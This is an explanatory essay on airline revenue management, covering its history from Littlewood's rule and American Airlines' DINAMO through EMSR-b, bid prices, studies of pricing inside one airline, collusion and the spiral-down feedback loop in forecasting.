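# Airline revenue management as evidence about interacting optimizers

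## What is airline revenue management, and how did it spread?

Airline revenue management is the practice of deciding, as bookings arrive, which fares to keep on sale for a fixed number of seats. Older texts call it yield management. American carriers began to automate it around the time the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, and by the end of the century most of the world's large airlines had software for it. Each airline uses its software to raise its own revenue, on routes where rivals run similar software. Such an airline is an optimizer, meaning a system or organisation that chooses actions to raise a measured objective. The industry therefore offers some forty years of evidence about what happens when several optimizers share a market.

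### The problem of the unsold seat

An unsold seat is worthless once the aircraft has left. The airline sets the number of seats when it schedules the flight, and it pays for the crew, the aircraft and nearly all the fuel whether or not the seats are filled, so selling a seat at almost any fare is better than leaving it empty.

Airlines struggle to decide how many cheap seats to sell early because the customers who pay most tend to book last. A family books its holiday weeks ahead and looks for a low price, while a business traveller books a few days ahead at an employer's expense. If an airline sells too many cheap seats early, it has to turn the business traveller away, but if it holds back too many, it flies with empty seats. McGill and van Ryzin (1999) point out in *Revenue Management* that holding back a fixed percentage of seats does not solve this, because booking behaviour varies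 with the route, the season, the day and even the hour. They also explain that airlines aim to maximise revenue rather than profit because their costs hardly change with the number of passengers in the short run, so maximising one is nearly the same as maximising the other.

### From regulated fares to American's seat-control system

For forty years US airlines had little chance to work on this problem. From 1938 the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. It approved most general fare increases and usually disallowed discounts, because it held that they hurt competitors or discriminated between passengers (Borenstein and Rose, 2007, *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*). Airlines competed by adding flights instead, and by the early 1970s the average flight was less than half full. The Board began to tolerate discounts in 1976.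 In October 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out the Board's powers by 1983 and the Board itself by 1985.

The basic mathematics came earlier, from Britain. In the early 1970s the state carrier BOAC, later part of British Airways, sold cheaper "earlybird" seats to people who booked at least 21 days ahead. In 1972 Ken Littlewood, of its operations research team, proposed a rule for when to stop selling them. The airline should accept a discount booking as long as its fare exceeds the revenue the airline can expect from saving the seat for a full-fare customer.

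American Airlines launched its Super Saver fares in April 1977. Robert Crandall, then its head of marketing, is usually credited with the reasoning behind them. American was already flying surplus seats at almost no extra cost, so it could sell them as cheaply as any low-cost rival, provided its business customers did not buy them too. To keep those customers on higher fares, American required a long stay and an advance purchase (accounts vary between 14 and 30 days) for the cheap tickets, and limited how many it sold on each flight. At first it set aside the same share of seats on every flight. American found that flights differed too much for that, so it built a system called DINAMO to calculate the number for each one. The data came from SABRE, the computerised reservation system that American had developed with IBM and had been running in full since 1964.

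American's system became famous through its competition with People Express, a no-frills carrier that started in 1981 with fares 50 to 70 per cent below those of the major airlines. Van Ryzin and Talluri (2005) give the field's usual account in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*. In 1984 People Express had revenue of nearly $1 billion and a record profit of $60 million. In January 1985 American fully implemented DINAMO and matched or undercut the lowest discount fare in every market it served, because it could now control how many discount seats it sold on each departure. By 1986 People Express was losing over $160 million a year, and that September its owners sold it to Continental. Donald Burr, the chief executive of People Express, later said, "What changed was American's ability to do widespread Yield Management".

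There are reasons to be cautious about this story. Burr was explaining the failure of his own company, and the quotation comes from a book by Robert Cross, who had helped to develop such systems. According to the historian Guillaume Yon in INFORMS's *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, American was calculating seat allocations for two fare classes from 1982 but did not complete DINAMO until 1988, after People Express had gone. Airline failures were also common at the time. Borenstein and Rose count 48 carriers that left the industry between 1984 and 1987. American probably had enough control over its seats in 1985 to afford deep discounts. But its managers made the decision to undercut People Express everywhere, and nobody can say how long the smaller airline would have lasted against a rival without the software.

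### How the practice spread, and what it earned

Airlines that lacked such systems hurried to get them. In the late 1980s Peter Belobaba, who was working with Delta, extended Littlewood's rule to many fare classes. A fare class is a group of fares that share one allocation of seats on a flight. His method, Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, is a heuristic, a simple rule used in place of a full calculation of the best action. It let airlines open and close up to 26 classes on flights up to a year away, and they still use it. In December 1991 the Los Angeles Times article *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers* described yield management as the industry's most lucrative innovation since deregulation.

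The best-known estimate of revenue management's value comes from American Airlines, which put the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year to follow (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992, *Yield Management at American Airlines*). Borenstein and Rose equate the annual figure to roughly 5 per cent of revenue. Van Ryzin and Talluri give 4 to 5 per cent as the usual estimate across airlines, about as much as many of them earned in total profit in a good year. American had a reason to favour a large number, since it had set up a company to sell its decision tools, but estimates from elsewhere are close to its own.

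FlightGlobal published a simulation of two airlines in which the gains from yield management did not come only at a rival's expense. When both airlines practised it, both gained by similar amounts and total market revenue rose by 8.3 per cent. When only one did, the other filled up with the low-fare passengers its rival had turned away, and then had no room for late bookers at high fares.

In the 1990s airlines extended the calculation from single flights to whole networks. After deregulation the large US airlines had rebuilt their routes around hubs, where passengers change planes, and this exposed a flaw in controlling each flight separately. The single-flight method might refuse a passenger with a cheap ticket for two flights to make room for one with an expensive ticket for just one of them, even when the first would bring in more revenue. Airlines fixed this by calculating a minimum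 price for a seat on each flight, called the bid price, and accepting a booking only if its fare exceeded the sum of the bid prices for its flights. Scandinavian Airlines had a system of this kind in 1992, and American switched to one in 1998. Borenstein and Rose cite simulation estimates of an extra gain of 1 to 2 per cent of revenue.

Low-cost carriers then undid part of the original design. Airlines such as Ryanair and easyJet sold tickets without the old restrictions, so anyone could buy a low fare, even close to departure. By 2003, the surviving low-cost carriers in the United States competed on 45.5 per cent of the older airlines' routes, according to government figures that the antitrust defence lawyer Paula Render (2016) cites in *The Airlines Industry, Concentration, and Allegations of Collusion*. The established carriers had based their forecasts on the assumption that each fare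 class drew separate customers. This assumption failed once the restrictions loosened, because a business traveller could then buy the cheap ticket whenever it was on sale.

Most recently, airlines have been moving from fixed fare classes to prices that can take any value between the old steps, and using machine learning to choose them. Delta (2025) told three US senators that it was testing price recommendations from the company Fetcherr, that its analysts reviewed them, and that it did not use personal data to set prices for individuals. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* that airlines were using AI to reprice seats in real time, at the expense of bargain fares. A month later, Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, quoted Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, as saying that the airline used only a small fraction of its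 data, including its pricing data. Leff's headline describes Delta as setting a different price for every passenger, which goes well beyond Bastian's remark.

### The path of a fare

*Managing Airfares Under Competition* (Cohen, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2023) reports the fares that American, Delta and United had on file in February 2020 for a round trip from Austin to Seattle, leaving on 22 June and returning three days later. All three airlines had the same lowest fare, $168, and an almost identical ladder of about 25 fare classes above it.

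Each airline creates its own fare ladder, and no single person or program designs all of it. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) used internal data from one large US airline and found that the network planning, pricing and revenue management departments each supply inputs to the heuristic that produces the price. The resulting prices did not fit a model of the firm as one rational decision-maker, so an airline is an optimizer only in a loose sense. To build the ladder, staff choose the lowest fare and preset formulas generate the rest.

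The airline then files its fares with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), an airline-owned database through which carriers distribute fares. Each fare carries conditions, such as how far ahead the customer must buy and whether the ticket is refundable. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026), which describes a trial at a global airline for pricing extras beyond the ticket itself, had to express its model's output as plain rules over a short list of attributes because ATPCO's framework supports nothing more complex. Delta files several times a day. ATPCO said in 2017 that the number of fare changes it processed had risen from 1.5 million to 3.9 million a day in under ten years.

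ATPCO sends the $168 fare to its subscribers in updates that go out as often as every hour. ATPCO's *Pricing Data* reports that the database holds 357 million fares and claims that ATPCO plays a part in 87 per cent of airline offers worldwide. Subscribers include the reservation systems that travel agencies and booking sites query. When a customer asks for a flight from Austin to Seattle, the reservation system works out which filed fares apply to the trip. All these systems process fares by rules set out in ATPCO's documents, according to *ATPCO & SITA*, a page from Travelport, one of the companies that run them.

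Whether a customer can buy a fare on file also depends on the booking limit for its class, which is the largest number of seats the airline will sell in that class. The airline's revenue management system calculates these limits in advance because there is no time to weigh each request. McGill and van Ryzin cite a 1995 report of five thousand transactions a second at peak times. When a request arrives, the reservation system only checks whether the class is open. If it is, and the customer meets the conditions, $168 appears on the screen. If not, the customer sees the next higher fare that is still open. Each sale uses up a seat and adds to the booking records that the airline uses to forecast demand for later flights.

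Rivals can see an airline's filed fares and current offers, but very little of how it gets from one to the other. Any subscriber can read the filed fares. Cohen and colleagues bought a subscription and collected more than three million of them, from 204 airlines. ATPCO also sells packaged data for studying competitors. Anyone who searches for a flight can see current offers. The airline keeps private its forecast, its booking limits and its protection levels, the numbers of seats it holds back from cheaper fare classes for later, higher-paying customers. A rival that finds the $168 class closed cannot tell whether bookings exceeded the forecast, the forecast itself changed, or an analyst intervened.

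The private part accounts for much of the difference between airlines' prices. Cohen and colleagues found that airlines' lowest fares matched on 96.5 per cent of the itineraries they sampled, even where one airline's trip was plainly worse. For example, Air France and Royal Air Maroc offered Montreal to Toulouse at the same starting fare, although Royal Air Maroc's trip took 27 hours longer. Within a few days, Air France's price had risen to $1,194 and Royal Air Maroc's to only $831.

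### Competition, agreement and what lies between

Matching fares can be a sign of competition or of its absence, depending on what each airline would gain by changing its fare. Suppose two airlines fly the same route once a week and each can charge $200 or $300. Suppose also that most travellers take the cheaper airline, that the airlines split the market when their prices are equal, and that a few more people fly when both charge $200. The invented figures below show each airline's revenue per flight.

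| | Airline B charges $200 | Airline B charges $300 |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline A charges $200** | A earns $18,000, B earns $18,000 | A earns $28,000, B earns $9,000 |
| **Airline A charges $300** | A earns $9,000, B earns $28,000 | A earns $24,000, B earns $24,000 |

A earns more by charging $200 than $300, whether B charges $300 ($28,000 against $24,000) or $200 ($18,000 against $9,000). The same holds for B, so both charge $200. This is a competitive equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. Both airlines would be better off if they both charged $300, but their customers would be worse off.

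There are two ways to stay at $300. Under explicit collusion the airlines agree to restrict competition, and they need not meet to do it: an agreement can take shape through signals, for instance announcements of future fares in a shared database. Under tacit collusion they sustain prices above the competitive equilibrium without any agreement. This can work because the airlines meet every week. An airline that cuts to $200 gains $4,000 in the first week. If its rival then matches the cut for good, it loses $6,000 in every week after that, compared with having left the price alone. An airline that foresees this may prefer to keep its fare up. (Over many weeks such restraint can itself be a Nash equilibrium, so "competitive equilibrium" here means that of a single week, with no threat of later retaliation.)

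A's gain from cutting its fare depends on how quickly B sees the cut. If B learns of it within the hour and matches it before many people have booked, A never collects most of its $4,000 and has less reason to cut. But public fares also help travellers compare prices, which gives airlines more reason to cut.

An observer cannot tell competition from collusion by equal prices alone, because the two airlines charge the same price in both the $200 cell and the $300 cell. The observer has to estimate the numbers in the table, which real airlines do not publish. Telling tacit from explicit collusion requires different evidence, about how the airlines arrived at their prices.

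## How does an airline's system set the price of a seat?

Airline staff file a range of fares in advance, so the system sets prices mostly by deciding when to close each fare class. When it closes the cheapest class, the displayed price rises, even though the filed fares stay the same.

### Littlewood's rule

Take a flight with only two fares, where the customers for the cheap fare book first. Van Ryzin and Talluri derive the best policy by looking at one seat at a time. Suppose the airline has x seats left and a customer asks for the cheap fare, p₂. If the airline accepts, it earns p₂ for certain. If it refuses, it still has x seats to sell at the high fare, p₁, and it will sell the last of them only if at least x high-fare customers turn up. Write D for the number who do. The airline should accept the cheap booking as long as

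p₂ ≥ p₁ × P(D ≥ x)

The right-hand side shrinks as x grows, because a tenth high-fare customer is more likely to appear than a fiftieth. At some number of seats, y, the two sides are equal:

P(D > y) = p₂ / p₁

This is Littlewood's rule, and y is the protection level, the number of seats the airline holds back for customers who will pay the high fare. The airline holds back seats until the chance of selling one more at the high fare falls to the low fare divided by the high fare.

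Say the aircraft has 100 seats and the fares are $300 and $120. The airline forecasts that high-fare demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, so that it will fall between 30 and 50 about two times in three. The fare ratio is 120/300, or 0.4, so the airline needs the number of seats that high-fare demand has a 40 per cent chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution that number is

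y = mean + z × standard deviation

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves 40 per cent of the distribution higher still. Here z is 0.253, so y is 40 + 2.53, or about 42.5 seats. The table shows what happens around that point.

| Seat held back | Chance that a high-fare customer takes it | Expected revenue from holding it |
|---|---|---|
| 30th | 84% | $252 |
| 40th | 50% | $150 |
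| 42nd | 42% | $126 |
| 43rd | 38% | $115 |
| 50th | 16% | $48 |

The 42nd seat is worth more than $120 and the 43rd is worth less, so the airline protects 42 seats and sets a booking limit of 58 on the cheap class.

If plenty of people want the $120 fare, the airline sells all 58 cheap seats and an average of 37 seats at $300, earning about $18,040. If it held no seats back for the $300 fare, it would sell all 100 at $120 and earn $12,000. Even under the best policy, an average flight leaves with about five empty seats, and on roughly two flights in five the airline turns away somebody who would have paid $300. It can't reduce one of these losses without increasing the other.

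The number of protected seats depends on the ratio of the fares and the forecast of high-fare demand, not on the size of the aircraft or the demand for cheap seats. The airline would protect the same 42 seats on an aircraft with 200. With a cheap fare of $200, it would protect about 36 seats, fewer than the 40 high-fare customers it expects, because beyond that point a certain $200 is worth more than the chance of a $300 sale. With a cheap fare of $60, it would protect about 48.

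An error in the forecast leads directly to an error in the protection level. If the airline expects 50 high-fare customers when the true average is 40, it protects 52 seats and its expected revenue drops to about $17,590. If it expects 30, it protects 32 seats and its expected revenue drops to about $17,400. These errors cost 2.5 and 3.5 per cent of revenue, a large part of the 4 to 5 per cent gain that airlines usually credit to revenue management.

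Forecasting is also harder than the example suggests. Once an airline closes a class, it has no record of the customers it refuses, so past bookings understate past demand. Airlines have to estimate the missing part, and *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) reviews several methods for doing so.

### Several fare classes

Real flights have many classes, and airlines normally nest their booking limits. If an airline gave each class a separate block of seats, it could refuse a $500 customer while $100 seats were still on sale. With nested limits, a customer for an expensive class can take any seat that is open to a cheaper class. The protection level for a class is then the number of seats held for that class and all the more expensive ones together, and the booking limit for the next class down is the number of seats that remain.

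Belobaba's heuristic comes in two versions, and airlines mostly use the second, EMSR-b. Number the classes from the most expensive down. To decide how many seats to keep for classes 1 to j, the airline pretends that these classes are a single class. The demand for this combined class, S, is the sum of the separate demands. Its fare is the average of the separate fares, weighted by the mean demand μ that the airline forecasts for each:

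average fare = (p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … + pⱼμⱼ) / (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μⱼ)

That leaves two classes, the combined one and the next one down, and the airline can apply Littlewood's rule to them:

P(S > yⱼ) = pⱼ₊₁ / average fare

If the demands are independent and normally distributed, their means and variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the airline can find yⱼ from the same formula as before. It repeats the calculation for every step of the ladder.

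Belobaba, in *Airline Revenue Management*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through a flight with 135 seats and six classes.

| Class | Fare | Mean demand | Standard deviation | Seats protected for this class and above | Booking limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | $670 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 135 |
| M | $550 | 17 | 8 | 23 | 129 |
| B | $420 | 10 | 6 | 37 | 112 |
| V | $310 | 22 | 9 | 62 | 98 |
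| Q | $220 | 27 | 10 | 95 | 73 |
| L | $140 | 47 | 14 | – | 40 |

The limit on the cheapest class, L, depends on demand for the five classes above it, which together have a mean demand of 88, a standard deviation of about 18 and an average fare of $390. Dividing L's $140 fare by $390 gives 0.36, so the airline reserves 95 seats for the higher classes, the number that their demand has a 36 per cent chance of exceeding. That leaves 40 seats for L, although the airline expects 47 people to want one. The forecasts in the table add up to exactly 135, the number of seats available, so everybody would get a seat if the forecasts were all correct. The airline still refuses some L customers because demand for the higher classes may exceed the forecast, and an extra customer in those classes pays much more.

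The airline repeats the calculation as departure approaches. In Belobaba's example, the airline has sold 72 seats by a later date, and class Q is selling faster than expected. The airline first forecast 27 bookings in Q, but 17 people have already booked and it now expects another 20. The new calculation protects all 63 remaining seats for Q and the classes above it. Raising the forecast for this one class therefore closes class L and raises the flight's lowest price by 57 per cent, from $140 to $220. Belobaba says that a substantial part of the revenue gain comes from these revisions. Analysts can reject the software's recommendations, and he considers their judgement important when demand surges for a reason not covered by the system's data, such as a special event.

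The 135 seats can also exceed the number of physical seats on the plane, because airlines sell extra tickets to allow for passengers who never turn up. These no-shows were typically 10 to 15 per cent of final bookings in the United States when Belobaba gave the lecture. Airlines choose the number of tickets that minimises the combined expected cost of empty seats and of passengers left behind at the gate. Belobaba estimates that overbooking can gain an airline as much as controlling fare classes.

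To maximise expected revenue exactly, an airline would work backwards from departure, calculating V(x), the most revenue it can expect from x remaining seats at each stage. It would accept a booking only if the fare were at least V(x) − V(x − 1), the future revenue it gives up by having one seat fewer, which economists call the seat's opportunity cost. Van Ryzin and Talluri report that in Belobaba's own studies the heuristic EMSR-b came within 0.5 per cent of the optimal revenue, while the older version, EMSR-a, could fall short by nearly 1.5 per cent. A comparison on Lufthansa data found neither clearly better. Airlines had built these heuristics into their software before anyone published exact methods for more than two fare classes, and many practitioners think better forecasts would earn them more than better optimisation. Van Ryzin and Talluri agree that forecasts matter but find the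 resistance to exact methods partly irrational, since the exact calculation takes very little computing.

The 0.5 per cent figure measures EMSR-b against the best solution to the same simplified problem, in which each customer wants only one class. It does not measure how far an airline falls short of the best it could do with real customers.

### Connecting passengers and bid prices

Airlines set a bid price for each flight, which is the minimum price for a seat. For passengers who change planes, they compare the fare with the sum of the bid prices for their flights. On a single flight, using a bid price is another way of applying Littlewood's rule. In the 100-seat example, the airline accepts a $120 fare when 43 seats are left, because the bid price is $115, but refuses it when 42 are left, because the bid price has risen to $126. The airline has to update the bid price as seats sell, because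 with a fixed one it would keep selling to anyone who offered more until the aircraft was full.

Belobaba gives an example with three flights in a row, from A to B, B to C and C to D, with bid prices of $34, $201 and $169. A passenger flying only from B to C can buy the $223 fare but not the $197 one. For the trip from A to C, the fare has to exceed $34 + $201 = $235, so the airline accepts $262 and refuses $231. From A to D it has to exceed $404, so the airline refuses $379. The passenger offering $379 would pay more than the one flying from B to C for $223, but would take scarce seats on two flights.

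An airline can find bid prices by solving a linear program for its whole network. It chooses how many seats to give each combination of trip and fare so as to maximise total revenue, without exceeding the mean forecast demand for any combination or the number of seats on any flight. The solution also shows how much extra revenue one more seat on each flight would bring in, which the airline uses as that flight's bid price. The method treats the mean forecast as certain. Belobaba reports that different ways of calculating bid prices produce similar gains in simulations, and that good data and accurate forecasts make a bigger difference.

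Adding up bid prices is itself an approximation. Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, show this with two connecting flights, each with one seat left, and two booking periods to go. In the first period, there is a 40 per cent chance that a customer asks for the whole trip at $500, and a 30 per cent chance for each flight that a customer asks for it alone at $250. In the second period, there is an 80 per cent chance that a customer asks for the whole trip, again at $500, and no one asks for a single flight.

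If the airline keeps both seats for the second period, it can expect $400. If it sells either one, the other becomes worthless, since nobody will want it by itself. The airline should therefore refuse $250 for a single seat and accept $500 for both. But to refuse $250 on each flight, it has to set both bid prices above $250, and their sum is then above $500, so it refuses the through passenger as well. The best policy earns $440 on average, while a policy based on bid prices earns at most $400. Separate prices can't describe the value of these seats, because losing either one costs the airline the full $400 that the two are worth together. Talluri and van Ryzin prove that this problem shrinks when flights have many seats and many customers, as long as the airline uses the right bid prices. For a large airline, it is probably a minor source of error compared with the forecasts.

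### What the calculation takes for granted

EMSR-b rests on several assumptions that nobody in the industry believes to be strictly true, and some do much more damage than others.

The formula assumes that bookings arrive in order, cheapest class first, and that the airline sets the limits only once. Neither assumption is a serious problem. Cheap bookings mostly come first because of advance-purchase rules, and if expensive ones came first, the airline could accept everybody. Recalculating the limits frequently corrects much of the remaining error. The formula also assumes that the airline cares only about average revenue, which is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of flights.

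Another assumption is that demand for different classes varies independently. But a trade fair or a storm can raise or lower demand for all of them at once. The airline can include such events in its forecast if it can predict them, but surprises that affect every class remain a weakness.

By far the most important assumption is that demand for each class does not depend on what else is on sale. The forecast of 40 high-fare customers in the first example has to hold whether the $120 fare is open or closed. Van Ryzin and Talluri say this is justified only if the restrictions separate customers so well that nobody buys down to a cheaper class, and the fares are so far apart that nobody buys up when a cheaper class closes. They say that neither is really true in practice.

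Airlines tried hard to keep business travellers from buying cheap tickets by attaching restrictions to them. Belobaba lists American's return fares from Boston to Seattle on 1 October 2001. The cheapest cost $458 and required the customer to book 21 days ahead and stay over a Saturday night, while an unrestricted economy ticket cost $2,262. Belobaba says that studies found the Saturday-night stay to be the most effective restriction, because few business travellers wanted to stay the extra night to save their employer money. Even so, he notes, many of them bought restricted fares. Loosening the restrictions does further damage, because the airline then learns from sales figures that its own booking limits have distorted.

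None of these formulas includes another airline's prices or remaining seats either. Competition can affect the result only through the formula's inputs: the fares on the ladder, which staff may have matched to a competitor's, and the forecasts, which reflect past sales in a market the competitor shared.

### One airline from the inside

The formulas take fares, capacity and forecasts as given, so the quality of the price depends on where those numbers come from. At the large US airline in the 2024 study by Hortaçsu and colleagues, the fares come from the pricing department, the capacity from network planning and the forecasts from revenue management.

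*Demand estimation with infrequent purchases and small market sizes* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by the same five economists, describes the kind of data involved. The data cover nearly 300,000 flight departures between August 2018 and August 2019, and include each flight's price and number of nonstop bookings on each day before it left, as well as searches on the airline's website. Each day, on average, about two people searched for a given route and departure date, and each flight sold 0.2 nonstop tickets. There were no sales in 89 per cent of the daily observations.

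The data are valuable because they include searches. An airline that sells no tickets on a Tuesday may have had no visitors, or it may have had ten who found the fare too high, and the booking records would be the same either way. The economists modelled sales as the number of visitors multiplied by the probability that each one buys. They allowed for two types of customer, and called the more price-sensitive type leisure travellers and the other business travellers.

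Airlines charge more when demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct for this, the economists relied partly on scheduled price changes. When a 14-day advance-purchase discount expires, the price rises whether or not demand has changed that day, so the drop in sales shows how customers respond to the price itself. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in a flight's fare cuts its sales by about 1.2 per cent on average. Standard methods applied to the same data gave implausibly low estimates of between 0 and 0.13 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the method, although the economists have good reasons for preferring theirs.

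In the main study, Hortaçsu and colleagues compared a demand model estimated from sales and searches with the demand curves the airline believed it faced, which they recovered from its forecasting data. They found errors in every part of the pricing process.

The pricing department put some fares on the ladder that were so low that demand was inelastic, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise would lose less than 1 per cent of sales. Raising such a fare would earn the airline more money today and keep more seats for later, so the airline seems to have had no reason to offer it. Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, a university press release, reports that the ladder nearly always included a fare that was too low even by the airline's own estimates, because the pricing department did not use the company's demand predictions when it chose the fares. The fares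 were also far apart, sometimes by $100 or more. When the airline would have liked to raise a price by $100, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time, because the ladder otherwise had no fare at that level.

The revenue management department persistently forecast more demand than there was. EMSR-b also treats each flight separately, which is a flaw whatever forecasts it receives. If the cheap class on the 8 a.m. flight closes, some customers will switch to the airline's 10 a.m. flight, and the airline keeps their money. A system that ignores this will overestimate how much revenue it loses by charging more at 8 a.m. Wittman et al. (2018) simulated an airline with two flights and found that pricing them together raised revenue by 5 to 7 per cent over traditional revenue management. A real airline would probably gain less, because the simulated airline had no rivals. The new system also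 adjusted prices to estimates of what customers would pay, so the figure does not isolate the effect of customers switching flights.

### Why fixing one department changes little

Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated correcting the airline's many errors one department at a time and found that the corrections did not raise revenue.

An inflated forecast partly offsets a fare that is too low. Suppose that the lowest fare on the ladder for the earlier 100-seat flight is $120, which is too low even for early customers. With an accurate forecast of 40 high-fare customers, the airline sells 58 seats at $120. With an inflated forecast of 50, it sells only 48, so ten fewer people get an underpriced ticket. If the revenue management department corrects its forecast but the ladder stays the same, the airline puts those ten underpriced seats back on sale. If the pricing department corrects the ladder but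 the forecast stays inflated, the airline holds back seats that it could now sell at a sensible fare. Walsh reports that the inflated forecasts cut the number of underpriced tickets that customers saw by roughly 60 per cent.

It is less clear whether the staff inflate the forecasts for this reason. In an earlier version of the paper, Hortaçsu and colleagues described the situation as miscoordination and wrote that the teams did not optimally account for one another's biases. The published version concludes that the biases are consistent with each department maximising revenue, given the heuristic and the way the company divides the work. Olivia Natan, one of the economists, told Walsh that the airline might also be keeping some fares low to build customer loyalty or to avoid the attention of regulators. The data can show that the forecasts offset the low fares, but they are much weaker evidence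 of anyone's intentions.

In either case, much of what looks like the behaviour of an algorithm comes from the organisation around it. The failure to account for substitution between flights comes from EMSR-b, but the low fares and inflated forecasts come from the airline's departments, and the software would have carried out better instructions too. Someone who saw only this airline's prices and assumed that it was maximising revenue would draw the wrong conclusions about its customers. Hortaçsu and colleagues warn against drawing inferences from a firm's pricing decisions alone.

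### What a unified airline would charge

The economists also simulated an airline without any of these problems. It acts as a single decision-maker, knows the demand they estimated, and finds the best price at each point by working backwards from departure instead of using EMSR-b. This airline earns more revenue but lowers welfare, the total benefit to travellers and the airline combined, so travellers lose more than the airline gains.

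According to the earlier version of the paper, corrected and coordinated inputs would lower fares for leisure travellers, raise them significantly for business travellers, and lead the airline to move a good deal of its capacity from one group to the other. This fits the companion paper's finding that, on a route where the airline had no nonstop rival, nearly all customers were price-sensitive months before departure and almost none were in the last days. Demand close to departure may have been inelastic even at the high fares the airline was already charging, in which case a better-coordinated airline would charge late customers more. Some of them would then not travel, even though they valued the trip at more than the seat was worth to anyone else, and this would reduce the total benefit.

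This result counts against the assumption that better optimisation is good for the market as a whole. Poor coordination between this airline's departments let late-booking customers pay less than a more capable system would have charged them. But leisure customers paid more because of it, so the result doesn't show that poor coordination is good for travellers in general. Nobody has observed the unified airline, either. Its effects are estimated with a demand model that has to predict how business travellers would react to fares well above those they normally saw, where the model has the least data.

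The study also covers only one company, which remains anonymous, so outsiders cannot check its practices against other evidence. The companion paper's sample covers thirteen months before the pandemic and only nonstop bookings. It also counts searches only on the airline's own site, and the economists scaled these up by assuming that people who shop elsewhere have the same preferences. The airline may have influenced what was published. Hortaçsu, Öry and Williams (2022) disclose in *Dynamic Price Competition*, a related project that also used an anonymous airline's data, that the company had the right to delete confidential information it had supplied.

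Walsh's press release describes the system as representative of airlines around the world. That is plausible for the general design. EMSR-b is widely used, and Belobaba's lecture describes it as standard for revenue management to take fares and capacity as given, so other airlines probably divide the work similarly. Assuming that they also make the same errors in the same directions is a much bigger step. An airline whose forecasts were too low would sell too many cheap seats, and correcting that fault alone might help it a great deal.

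A study of one airline's departments also cannot establish how its pricing habits perform against competitors. *Dynamic Price Competition* compares simple pricing rules like this airline's with fully competitive behaviour in a model with rivals, and finds that the simple rules raised revenues by 4 to 5 per cent.

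## What happens when a system learns from sales that it shaped?

An airline forecasts demand for its next flights from the bookings on its earlier ones. Those bookings depended partly on the airline's own booking limits, because customers could only buy what was open. If the airline treats those bookings as a plain measure of demand, its past decisions affect its forecasts, which then affect its next decisions. This can happen even on a route where the airline has no competitors.

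### Two distortions in the booking record

Bookings stop measuring demand once a fare class closes. Suppose a class has a limit of 30 seats, and 25, 35 and 40 people want it on three successive flights. The airline records 25, 30 and 30 bookings, an average of 28.3, when the true average is 33.3. Statisticians call such data censored. *Gaussian Processes for Demand Unconstraining* (2017) describes recorded demand as accurate up to the booking limit and flat beyond it. Under EMSR-b, this does the most harm in the middle fare classes, because the formula never uses the demand forecast for the cheapest class, which closes most often, and the most expensive class closes only when the flight is full.

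Buy-down causes an airline to record customers in the wrong fare class. A traveller who would have paid $300 finds the $120 fare open and buys it, and the airline records one more low-fare customer, with no sign that the traveller would have paid more. This is probably common. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang report in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* that far more airline customers take the cheapest open fare than standard choice models predict. Buy-down is also harder to correct than censoring, because the total number of bookings is right. Even if an airline counted every person it turned away, it would still record customers who would have paid more as low-fare customers.

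### The loop in six flights

The earlier flight had 100 seats and fares of $300 and $120. The airline forecast 40 high-fare customers, give or take 10, and used Littlewood's rule to hold back 42.5 seats, the forecast plus a margin of 2.5. Now suppose the forecast is wrong about the customers. Exactly 90 people want to fly, and all of them would pay $300 but take the $120 fare if it is open.

The airline sells 57.5 seats at $120 before it closes the cheap class (the half seats keep the arithmetic simple). The other 32.5 customers pay $300. The airline had expected 40 customers at that price, so it lowers its forecast to 32.5, adds the same margin of 2.5, and holds back 35 seats on the next flight.

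| Flight | Seats held back | Sold at $120 | Sold at $300 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.5 | $16,650 |
| 2 | 35 | 65 | 25 | $15,300 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 17.5 | $13,950 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 10 | $12,600 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 2.5 | $11,250 |
| 6 | 5 | 90 | 0 | $10,800 |

Revenue falls by 35 per cent even though the customers stay the same, an effect called spiral-down. The airline would have earned $27,000 on every flight if it had never opened the cheap class.

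The protection level falls because of empty seats. With 90 customers and 100 seats, ten of the seats the airline held back stay empty, so high-fare sales are ten below the protection level on each flight, and the margin adds back only 2.5. With 97.5 customers, the shortfall would equal the margin and the level would stay at 42.5. With 99, the level would rise by 1.5 seats a flight until the cheap class closed for good. That would be the best possible policy, but the airline would reach it by luck, because the rule responds to how full the flights are and not to what customers are willing to pay.

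The forecast also becomes more accurate as the results get worse. It is 7.5 customers too high on each of the first five flights. From the seventh flight on, the airline expects no high-fare customers and gets none, so a manager who judged the system by comparing forecasts with sales would find nothing wrong.

The example is simplified. Real demand varies from flight to flight, some customers really can't pay $300, and airlines average over many past flights instead of copying the last one. They also revise their limits before departure, and analysts override them. These can slow or weaken the loop, but they don't remove the mistake behind it.

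### When the loop runs down, and when it doesn't

The general theory comes from *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006). The paper studies a single airline that operates the same flight repeatedly. Before each departure, the airline sets a protection level by Littlewood's rule. It then observes a quantity that it takes to be high-fare demand, updates its forecast and sets the next level.

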